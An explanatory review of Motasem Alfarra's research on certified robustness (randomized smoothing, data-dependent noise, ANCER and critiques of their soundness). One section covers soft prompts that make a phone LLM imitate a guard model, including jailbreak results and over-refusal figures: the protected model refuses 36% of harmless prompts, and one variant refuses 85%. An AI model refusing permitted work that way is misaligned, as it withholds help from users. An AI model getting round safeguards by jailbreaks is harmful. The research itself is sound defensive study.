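# Motasem Alfarra's research on certified adversarial robustness and test-time adaptation

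## Alfarra's career and the certificate his work builds on

Motasem Alfarra is a machine learning researcher at Qualcomm AI Research in Amsterdam. He studies robustness, which is whether a neural network still gives the right answer when its input differs from the data it learned from, because someone has tampered with the input or conditions have changed. During his doctorate, he and his co-authors worked on certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's prediction stays constant over a stated region around an input. They enlarged that region by choosing the amount of random noise separately for each input, and later, with a method called ANCER, by letting the region extend further in some directions than in others. He has also worked on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model during use based on the unlabelled data it receives. He and his colleagues proposed a way to compare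 such methods that takes into account how long they take to run.

According to his web page, Alfarra studied electrical engineering at Kuwait University from 2014 to 2018, then moved to King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia for a master's degree (2019–2020) and a doctorate (2020–2024). His supervisor was Bernard Ghanem, and KAUST lists him in its Image and Video Understanding Lab. He spent October 2021 to February 2022 at Oxford with Philip Torr, who had already written a paper with him, and then interned at Intel in Munich (August 2022 to January 2023) and at Qualcomm (May to September 2023). He joined Qualcomm AI Research as a researcher in September 2024, and a June 2026 paper still lists that affiliation.

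### From broken defences to proofs

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, each belonging to one class, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly, moving it a short distance across a boundary, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for an image a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change so small that the altered image looks the same to a person. They measure the change by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On that scale, a norm of 1.0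 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change a thousand pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

The early defences were empirical. In adversarial training, which Cohen and colleagues considered the most successful of them, the developer generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and adds them to the training data. Such defences are hard to check, because a failed attack on the finished network reveals very little about whether a stronger one would succeed. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a leading conference of 2018, all meant to hold against an attacker with full access to the network. They found that seven depended on making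 the gradient useless to the attacker. The adversarial examples still existed, and the three researchers developed attacks that got around the obstacle.

In the introduction to *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues write that many heuristic training methods "provided a false sense of security" because stronger attacks later defeated them. They say this pushed researchers towards networks whose output provably stays constant around each input.

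Such proofs were hard to get for large networks. An exact method determines whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input, but by 2019 nobody had made one work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even networks within that limit had to be trained in a way that weakened them. Conservative methods scale better but sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Cohen and colleagues knew of none that could handle a network good enough for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs.

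### Randomized smoothing

Their way round the problem was to stop certifying the network itself. Lecuyer and colleagues had shortly before proposed building a second classifier out of the first by adding noise, and Cohen and colleagues gave the operation the name randomized smoothing and worked out exactly how strong a guarantee it yields. One starts with any base classifier f. To classify an input x, one makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, runs f on each, and takes the class that comes up most often. That majority answer defines the smoothed classifier g. (Alfarra's papers average the network's class scores over the noisy copies where Cohen and colleagues count votes; the formula for the radius has the same form.)

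This gives a guarantee because the noisy copies of x form a cloud, and the noisy copies of a slightly altered input x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, so f receives nearly the same inputs in both cases and the vote cannot change much. The argument does not depend on how f works internally.

To turn the overlap into a number, let pA be the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, which takes a probability back to the corresponding z. Then g gives the same answer for every altered input within l2 distance R of x, where

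R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. For a given change δ, it finds the base classifier that returns the leading class least often around x + δ, among all those that return it with probability pA around x. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, this classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Around x + δ it returns the leading class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This probability is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA. In the worked case, a change of length 0.3 could lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75 at worst, and a change of length 0.64 could lower it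 to 0.5, where the leading class no longer has a majority.

Because that worst classifier is consistent with everything measured, no larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone. Getting a larger certificate therefore requires changing the noise, changing the base classifier, or using more information about that classifier. A larger σ increases the radius for given pA and pB, but it also obscures the images, so pA tends to fall and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. The usual measure of performance is certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. It counts only correct predictions because a wrong prediction can also be certified. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of the test images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, ordinary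 accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. They used one σ for all inputs, whereas Alfarra's data-dependent smoothing varies σ between inputs.

Cohen and colleagues estimate pA by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then a fresh set of 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. They replace pB with 1 minus that bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Because the bound comes from sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001, and Alfarra and colleagues kept that figure and both sample sizes in their experiments on data-dependent smoothing. The figure applies to each input separately, so over a test set of 10,000 images it allows for up to ten false certificates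 on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the confidence bound on pA stops just short of 1, and the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Exceeding that limit takes many more samples, and sampling is what makes the method slow. On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

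### A geometric description of decision boundaries

Cohen and colleagues presented smoothing as a way to avoid reasoning about a large network's decision boundaries, which they thought computationally infeasible. One of Alfarra's first papers, *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (2020), written with Bibi and others, studies decision boundaries directly in networks small enough to allow it. These networks have a single hidden layer: a linear map with a shift, then the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then a second linear map with a shift. The team used tropical geometry, which rests on an algebra where "adding" two numbers means taking the larger and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. In that algebra, each output of such a network is a difference of two polynomials. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) already had a similar result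 for sorting inputs into two categories by a single score, and Alfarra's team extended it to networks with several outputs. They proved that the decision boundary lies inside a larger set, called a tropical hypersurface, whose pieces are perpendicular to the edges of a polytope built from the network's weights. Some of those pieces may not separate any categories. The team used the polytope for pruning, the removal of weights a network can do without, by looking for a sparser network with nearly the same polytope. In two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, they removed about 90% of the weights in the fully connected layers with little loss of accuracy, though the theorem does not apply to networks that deep and the method is a heuristic there. They also used the polytope to illustrate the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a small one that trains equally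 well from the same starting weights. In a toy network with 40 hidden units, pruned networks kept the polytope's orientation best when they restarted from the original weights. The team also made adversarial examples for handwritten digits by working out how to shift a boundary past an input and converting that shift into a change of the input. They did not offer the attack as a rival to the best existing ones.

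### Views on reliability, and work on language models

Alfarra's stated reasons for studying robustness are practical. He begins the abstract of his doctoral thesis, which KAUST printed in the notice of his defence, by observing that neural networks perform worse under domain shifts and that such shifts are common in real applications. Domain shifts, also called distribution shifts, are differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. He treats deliberate attacks and accidental changes such as rotation as parts of one problem. The first study in the thesis shows that an attacker can manipulate the standard scores for judging image generators, and proposes a more robust version of one of them. He ends the abstract by stressing methods that are "both accurate and efficient". An earlier paper, *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2021), by Alfarra, Pérez and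 colleagues, has a more conceptual starting point. Others had noticed that networks hardened by adversarial training learn features that seem to match human perception. Alfarra's team asked whether, conversely, training for meaningful features makes a network more robust, and derived a certificate for classifiers that decide by distance to clusters.

Alfarra's web page now lists the safety of large language models (LLMs) first among his interests. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) deals with the safety of models that run on a phone. A common safety measure is to add a guard model, a second LLM that labels each answer safe or unsafe, and to replace answers labeled unsafe with a fixed refusal. But a phone has little memory to spare for a second model. Alfarra and his colleagues instead train a short sequence of vectors,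 called soft prompts, that goes in front of the user's text and makes the single model imitate the pair, without changing the model's own weights. During training, the model answers a prompt and the guard model estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The vectors are then adjusted until the model gives that answer or the refusal with roughly the same probabilities as the guarded pair.

This method also has a guarantee, though of a different kind from a smoothing certificate. Let p be the distribution of the guarded pair's responses to some prompt, and q that of the model with soft prompts. If responses are scored between −1 and 1, the average scores under p and q differ by at most 2·D(p, q), where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of responses. So if D is small, the model with soft prompts is about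 as safe as the guarded pair. But the theorem doesn't limit D for prompts outside the training data, and it doesn't cover a region of altered prompts around a given one. The evidence for those cases is experimental.

The experiments are fairly encouraging. The team trained on 10,000 prompts and tested on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, using a larger guard model from the same family as the scorer. On two of the four models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B, soft prompts raised the share of safe answers by 20% while adding less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory. A guard model more than doubles the computation per word fragment for Llama3-1B, the smallest main model, but adds only about 39% for Llama3-3B, so the saving from soft prompts depends on the main model's size. Against a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, soft prompts raised Llama3-3B's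 share of safe answers from 37% to 77%.

The size of the gain depends a good deal on the scorer. Without any protection, Llama3-1B answered 71% of the HarmBench requests safely according to the first scorer and 92% according to a guard model from another developer, so the gain on the second measure was only six points. Protection also made the model less useful. On a phone, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. The unprotected model refused 27% of 2,000 harmless prompts, while the guarded pair and the model with soft prompts each refused 36%, so the soft prompts seem to copy the guard's excess caution along with its protection. A variant trained with a different distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, refused 85%, which would make it close to useless.

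Qualcomm showed the method running on a phone at a conference in December 2025. Tindall, in *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content Moderation*, describes the demonstration as the first of its kind. Alfarra and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They expect that a strong attacker with full access to the model could break the method by targeting the soft prompts, and they write that no current method, including theirs, gives "complete immunity". Alfarra says nothing on his web page, in the thesis abstract or in these papers about catastrophic risk, regulation, or alignment beyond getting a model to refuse harmful requests.

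## Choosing the noise for each input, and whether the certificate holds

Cohen and colleagues smoothed every input with the same noise level σ, but any single value is a poor choice for some inputs. Alfarra and colleagues illustrate this with three correctly classified points at different distances from a decision boundary. Around the farthest point, the base classifier would give the same answer under much more noise, so a larger σ would give a larger certified radius. Around the middle point, some noisy copies cross the boundary, which lowers the leading class's probability and shrinks the radius. Around the nearest point, most copies may cross, and the smoothed classifier then misclassifies the input.

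The trade-off that Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet also appears on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.0 raised one classifier's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from zero to 19.3% but cut its ordinary accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0%. Heavy noise also hurts some classes more than others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) cites measurements in which increasing σ from 0.12 to 1 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on the best class was still 68%.

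An invented example shows how the best σ arises for one image. Suppose there are two classes, and the leading class has probability 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and 0.7 at σ = 1.0. With two classes the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives

- 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58,
- 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64,
- 1.0 × 0.52 ≈ 0.52.

The middle value is best here. For another image, farther from the boundary, the leading class might still have probability 0.95 at σ = 1.0. Its radius would then be 1.64, much larger than with σ = 0.5.

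### Fitting the noise by gradient ascent

Alfarra's team left the network's weights alone and looked for the σ that gives each input x the largest certified radius R, taking into account that pA and pB change with σ. The algorithm starts from the noise level used in training. At each step it draws a few noise samples, averages the network's class scores over the noisy copies, puts the two highest averages into the radius formula and computes the derivative of R with respect to σ. It then moves σ a little in the direction that increases R. After K steps, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues computes a radius using the final σ.

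The derivative with respect to σ is hard to estimate because σ determines the distribution that the samples come from, and a direct estimate is very noisy. The team used the reparameterization trick, which writes each noise sample as σ times a draw from the standard normal distribution. The random part then no longer depends on σ, so one can differentiate through the noisy image as through any other input to the network. Most of their experiments used a single noise sample per step. A run of 100 steps takes about 200 forward and backward passes through the network, which is little compared with the 100,000 samples used for the certificate. A simple grid search with the same amount of computation did worse than not adapting σ at all.

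Súkeník and colleagues found weaknesses in the objective. It cannot account for whether the prediction is correct, since the label of a new input is unknown. Also, if one class fills most of the input space, R grows without limit as σ grows, so limiting the number of steps helps keep σ reasonable. Alfarra and colleagues did not see this problem over the range they tried, where more steps kept raising certified accuracy, especially at large radii.

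The same optimisation can also be used during training. Before each weight update, the algorithm adjusts σ for every image in the batch, starting from that image's value in the previous pass through the data. An existing training routine then uses these values instead of one σ for all images.

### What the method gained

The experiments covered networks trained in three ways. Cohen and colleagues train on noisy images, SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the training objective that favours large certified radii. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5, in per cent.

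| Dataset and training method | Fixed σ | σ per input, certification only | σ per input, training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 40.1 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 46.7 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 49.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 54.6 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

Much of the gain comes without retraining. For the Cohen-trained networks on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius (the mean over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero) rose from 0.591 to 0.784, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.2%. Training with the method brought ordinary accuracy back to 79.8%. Each figure is the best over several training noise levels, but the team also tuned the number of steps for the adapted networks, which gives the method a small advantage in the comparison. They also applied the method to the l1 norm, the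 sum of the absolute pixel changes, using uniform noise. Certified accuracy at l1 radius 0.5 rose from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet.

In the abstract, Alfarra and colleagues claim improvements of "9% and 6%" over the strongest baseline at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their tables show smaller gains. SmoothAdv has the best fixed-noise result at that radius on both datasets, and the best adapted result exceeds it by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The abstract's numbers fit radius 0.25 better, where adapting the noise improved MACER by 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 (59.3% to 68.3%) and Cohen training by 6.0 on ImageNet (58.2% to 64.2%). However, the strongest CIFAR-10 baseline at that radius was SmoothAdv, at 62.4%, and adapted MACER exceeded it by 5.9 points.

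### Why the usual proof no longer applies

All these radii come from a formula whose proof requires the noise added to x and to an altered input x + δ to have the same σ. Data-dependent smoothing chooses σ again for x + δ and may arrive at a different value. Súkeník and colleagues derived the worst base classifier for this case. Its decision boundary is a sphere instead of a flat surface, so the formula for the radius does not follow.

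They also built a counterexample to the method in its original form, which applied the formula directly. The inputs are points in the plane, and the base classifier returns class 1 inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps increasing R, because only a tiny share of the noisy copies lands in the circle. At σ = 15 the formula already gives a radius of about 64, so the supposedly certified ball contains the origin. But when the algorithm starts at the origin with σ = 0.25, it lowers σ, nearly all the noisy copies stay inside the circle, and the prediction is class 1 rather than the class 0 predicted at (50, 0). Súkeník and colleagues concede that the case is somewhat extreme, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee.

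Their main theorem shows that in high dimensions a certificate leaves almost no room for σ to vary. Gaussian noise in N dimensions has a length close to σ√N. For a CIFAR-10 image N is 3,072, so noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. At σ = 0.4765, less than 5% lower, the typical length is 26.4. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise distributions by length alone and answer differently, even if both had the same centre. If the leading class has probability 0.999 at x, a proof that uses only that probability and the two noise levels cannot cover a neighbour whose σ is less than 95.3% of the σ at x. For ImageNet the figure is 99.4%. These are limits on what one can prove, and a real network may behave much better than the worst case. Still, a σ chosen by a short, noisy gradient ascent is unlikely to stay within 1% across a whole ball, and the algorithm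 does nothing to keep it there.

Súkeník and colleagues designed a noise rule that stays within the limit. It sets σ according to the average distance from x to its nearest training images, and σ changes by only 1 or 2% per unit of distance. The certificates are valid, but the gains are modest. The rule did better than constant noise when the base level was 0.12 or 0.25, and generally did worse at 0.5. Numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet.

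### Certification with a memory

Alfarra's team recognised the gap themselves and, in a later version of the paper, added a procedure to close it. The system stores every input it has classified, along with the prediction and the certified region. For a new input, it first computes σ, a prediction and a radius as before, then compares the new ball with each stored one. Nothing needs to change if the balls do not meet. If they do, there are three cases:

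- **The predictions agree.** The system stores the new input with its full region.
- **The predictions differ and the new input lies inside the stored ball.** The new input takes over the stored prediction, and its region shrinks to fit inside the stored ball.
- **The predictions differ and the new input lies outside the stored ball.** It keeps its own prediction, and its region shrinks until the two balls no longer overlap.

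Suppose the memory holds an image labelled "cat" with radius 1.0, and the classifier labels a new image "dog" with radius 0.7. If the new image is 0.6 away from the stored one, it is relabelled "cat" with radius 0.4. If it is 1.5 away, it stays "dog" but its radius shrinks to 0.5. Stored regions with different labels never overlap, and any later input that falls inside a region receives that region's label, so the certificate is true by construction.

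Súkeník and colleagues accept that this removes direct contradictions within one session, but they think it has serious drawbacks. Predictions depend on the order in which inputs arrive, so an attacker who gets a misclassified input in early could impose its label on later inputs that would otherwise be classified correctly. They argue that a fair test would report the worst result over all orderings of the test set. The system must also store every input it has seen, and a car camera running at 30 frames a second would add about 2.6 million images a day. The guarantee is also local, whereas an ordinary smoothing certificate holds on every device at any time. Two phones with the same classifier but separate memories may disagree inside a region that one of them has certified, and wiping a phone's memory voids its certificates.

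The objection they consider most serious is that once the memory enforces consistency, the proof does not depend on the radius formula, so any other way of assigning radii would be just as valid. To show this, they describe a deliberately naive method: classify each image with the plain network, or with very little noise, and give every image the same radius. They estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would be safe for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because the images are far enough apart that the balls would not overlap. Certified accuracy at radius 4 would then equal ordinary accuracy, perhaps 80%, whereas data-dependent smoothing never exceeded 0.7% even at radius 2.5. The naive method's certificates would be valid in the same sense as those of data-dependent smoothing, but nobody would take them seriously.

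Alfarra and colleagues discuss arbitrary radii in an appendix, without mentioning the critique. They report that in all their experiments no two images with different predictions had overlapping regions, so the memory never changed a result. They attribute this to the large distances between images, the smoothness of the classifier and the moderate values of σ. They say arbitrary radii would lower certified accuracy. With large radii, new inputs would fall into old regions and receive wrong labels or smaller radii, while small radii would leave little robustness to report.

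This does not answer the naive rival. Its radius is small enough to avoid collisions on the test set, so every image keeps its label and its full radius, yet it is larger than any radius smoothing certified there. The absence of overlaps in the team's own experiments makes the rival more plausible, since it confirms how sparse the test images are. Their argument would be convincing for a much denser stream of inputs, where large arbitrary balls would start to collide, but they did not test one. The absence of overlaps also does not support the certificates without the memory. An adversarial example is a new point close to a test image, and comparing test images with one another does not check such points. A relevant experiment would search inside each claimed ball for an altered input whose own σ leads to a different answer.

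The results establish only that, for each test image, a classifier using that image's σ everywhere would have the stated radius there, with the usual small chance of sampling error. They do not provide a single classifier, independent of its history, that has all those radii at once. One remedy would be to store noise levels instead of labels, as in a scheme Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which gives every input in a region the same σ. The formula would then help justify the certificate again, but the problems of order, storage and synchronisation would remain. ANCER, the team's method for regions of other shapes, uses the same kind of memory as data-dependent smoothing.

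### Varying the noise without a memory

Later researchers have treated soundness as the central difficulty. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) calls remedies such as a memory or a fixed noise distribution the "price paid for soundness", because they reduce performance.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) avoids the memory by using a short list of fixed noise levels. The system tries the largest σ first and accepts the answer if the leading class's probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it moves down to the next σ. The certified radius is the smaller of the usual radius at the accepted level and the distance within which no noisier level could become confident in a different class. Combined with a retrained denoiser, the method raised ordinary accuracy in one comparison from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy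 at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) let the system adapt only to a noisy view of the input, so the noise also limits an attacker's influence over the adaptation. They combine the effects of several views using a method from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about its input. If the system views an input several times with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the radius is the same as for a single view with noise level 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …), even when each view depends on the results of earlier ones. Two views at about 0.71 are thus equivalent to one at 0.5. In their image classifier, the first view produces a mask that hides irrelevant pixels, so the second needs less noise.

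The masking helps against attacks that can change each pixel only by a bounded amount (the L∞ norm). In a test of detecting whether a face's mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy at radius 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet the gains were at most 1.6 points. Certifying one small image took about 26 seconds instead of 12. The masking brings no such gain for the L2 norm, which Alfarra's team used. Lyu and colleagues, who thank Alfarra for discussions, leave a fully adaptive σ similar to his to future work. *AdaptDel* (2025) applies input-dependent smoothing beyond images, with a sound method for sequences of varying length that uses random deletions instead of Gaussian noise.

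The closest successor to Alfarra's method is the dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues. They prove that the standard radius remains valid if σ is constant inside the certified ball, even if it varies elsewhere. To guarantee this, they train a second network to choose σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and smooth that network too. The second network's certificate gives a radius within which the choice of σ cannot change. The classifier's certificate gives another radius for the chosen σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. If each certificate may fail with probability 0.0005, the combined result fails with probability at most 0.001. The system needs no record of earlier inputs, and they formalised the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Certifying an image takes about 60% longer than with fixed noise.

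On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier reached a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5, against 39.2% for Jeong and Shin's method. But when dual smoothing and fixed noise used the same untuned classifier, the best fixed level did better at each of three radii. Dual smoothing certified 41.3% at radius 0.5 and 19.9% at radius 1.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 49.5% and 28.6%. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 0.5 can certify nothing and dual smoothing certified 3.5%, but a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 4.9%. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system covers the whole range of radii. Alfarra's team, by contrast, reported gains over the best fixed noise level at nearly every radius. The comparison is rough because the networks and noise levels differ, but part of the gap is probably certified accuracy that dual smoothing loses by having to prove that σ stays constant. Alfarra's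 team avoided that proof by using the memory.

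## Certificates for other shapes, deformations and new domains

Data-dependent smoothing changes the size of the certified ball but not its shape. The ball's radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest decision boundary. If one boundary is 0.3 away from an image and every other direction is safe up to a distance of 2, the radius is still at most 0.3. Such cases are probably common, since only a few directions within a small ball around an image tend to lead to adversarial examples. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the certified region extend further in some directions than in others, which makes the certificate anisotropic.

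### From a ball to an ellipsoid

ANCER gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels) its own noise level σᵢ, instead of using one σ for all.

The proof uses a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose that each class's score changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a change δ, the leading class has lost at most L‖δ‖ and the runner-up has gained at most L‖δ‖. The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as

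‖δ‖ < (gA − gB)/(2L),

where gA and gB are the two classes' scores at the original input. This holds for any classifier, but finding a useful L for an ordinary neural network is hard. Smoothing removes the difficulty, because averaging over known noise limits the rate of change whatever the network does. With Gaussian noise, L equals 1 if one applies Φ⁻¹ to the scores and measures distance in units of the noise, dividing each δᵢ by σᵢ. The prediction then stays constant for every change that satisfies

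√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Eiras and colleagues call r the gap. The region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance rσᵢ along the i-th axis. If all the σᵢ are equal, the ellipsoid is the ball from Cohen and colleagues' result. One can also derive the ellipsoid by rescaling each colour value so that its noise has standard deviation 1, applying Cohen and colleagues' formula, and scaling back. Two papers from 2020 already had a similar result in their appendices, with more complicated proofs.

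The same argument works for the l1 norm with uniform noise. If the noise on the i-th colour value ranges from −λᵢ to λᵢ, the certificate covers every change δ with |δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δₙ|/λₙ ≤ pA − pB. This region is a generalized cross-polytope, which in two dimensions is a stretched diamond.

### What ANCER maximizes

Regions of different shapes need a common measure. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's and is larger. To measure by how much, they use the proxy radius, the radius of the ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid:

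R̃ = r(σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n).

The largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid has radius r·min σᵢ, and this is the figure to compare with an ordinary certified radius.

In two dimensions, with noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 and a gap of 1, the region is an ellipse that reaches 0.25 along the first axis and 1.0 along the second. The enclosed ball has radius 0.25, and the proxy radius is √(0.25 × 1.0) = 0.5. A change of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second is inside the ellipse, although its length of about 0.81 exceeds both radii. A change of 0.3 along the first axis alone is outside, although it is shorter than the proxy radius.

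For each input, ANCER looks for the noise levels that maximize the proxy radius while keeping the enclosed ball at least as large as the best ball from data-dependent smoothing. This constrained problem is hard to solve, so the team replaced the constraint with a bonus in the objective proportional to the enclosed ball's radius. The search starts from the single σ that data-dependent smoothing found, keeps every σᵢ at or above it, and takes 100 gradient steps with 100 noise samples per step.

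Even with the bonus and the lower limit on σᵢ, the ellipsoid may not contain the earlier ball, because the gap may shrink as the noise grows. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 by Cohen and colleagues' method, the largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid was at least as large as the ball certified by either rival method for 83% of the test images. For the other 17%, the ellipsoid therefore left out part of a ball that another method had certified.

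### Results

The table gives results for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. Certified accuracy is in per cent, and the last column is the average time to certify an image.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | ACR | Mean proxy radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 86 | 51 | 27 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, data-dependent | 82 | 62 | 39 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 | 1.8 |
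| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 70 | 56 | 41 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 | 109.5 |
| ImageNet, data-dependent | 71 | 59 | 46 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 | 136.0 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 | 147.0 |

The accuracies and the average certified radius (ACR) refer to the enclosed ball, so ANCER improves even on the measure that favors competing methods. Of the 500 ImageNet images the team tested, nearly all that ANCER classified correctly had a certified radius of at least 0.5.

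The figures overstate a single network's performance because they combine networks trained at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the best single network had an ACR of 0.497 with fixed noise, 0.824 with data-dependent smoothing and 1.025 with ANCER, which is the same order but with much lower values. The fixed-noise result at radius 0.5 is also higher in this table than in the paper on data-dependent smoothing (51% against 40.1%), so the table's numbers are best compared with each other.

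ANCER maximizes the volume of an ellipsoid, yet it gives a larger ball than data-dependent smoothing, which maximizes the ball directly. To test whether data-dependent smoothing had stopped too early, Eiras and colleagues gave it 100 more steps, matching ANCER's total. The smallest noise level in each ANCER solution was then about the same as the single σ from data-dependent smoothing, but ANCER's gap was clearly larger. ANCER had added the extra noise mostly to background pixels, which made the smoothed classifier more confident. For some images the largest noise level was five times the smallest.

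The noise levels have to suit the individual image. Performance fell considerably when the team averaged them over all images and used that average for every image. ANCER's guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of memory as data-dependent smoothing, with the weaknesses that Súkeník and colleagues described. If anything, ANCER depends on this memory more heavily, because it tunes thousands of noise levels for each image instead of one.

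The gains also depend on how the network was trained. With MACER training, which rewards large certified radii, ANCER's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 was 34%, below fixed noise (37%) and data-dependent smoothing (40%). ANCER also gave a lower ACR than fixed noise for three of the four MACER networks.

### How to read the volume

In 3,072 dimensions, a proxy radius 10% larger means a volume larger by a factor of 1.1³⁰⁷², or about 10¹²⁷. The proxy radius is therefore more sensible to report than the volume, but it is still a poor measure of the worst case. An ellipsoid that extends 1.0 along 3,071 axes and 0.25 along the last has a proxy radius of 0.9995, almost the same as that of a ball of radius 1. Yet its certificate does not cover a change of 0.3 along the short axis, which is the kind of axis an attacker who knows the network will look for.

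The l1 results on ImageNet are an example of this. ANCER doubled the mean proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513, while the ACR of the enclosed ball only went from 0.729 to 0.730. On CIFAR-10, the ACR of the enclosed ball grew slightly, from 0.946 to 0.980. A larger volume helps describe where a classifier is stable, and it may matter for accidental changes, which aren't chosen to follow the worst direction, but the enclosed ball is the safer measure against a deliberate attacker.

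### Limits, and rotated ellipsoids

The run times in the table apply to classification as well as certification, though they look modest next to the gains. With fixed noise, a user who only wants a prediction can skip the certificate and use far fewer noisy copies, but ANCER combines prediction and certification in a single procedure that includes comparing each new input with the stored ones. To limit the run time, Eiras and colleagues suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated and using a k-d tree search structure to avoid comparing every pair. They recommend ANCER for offline uses where speed is not critical.

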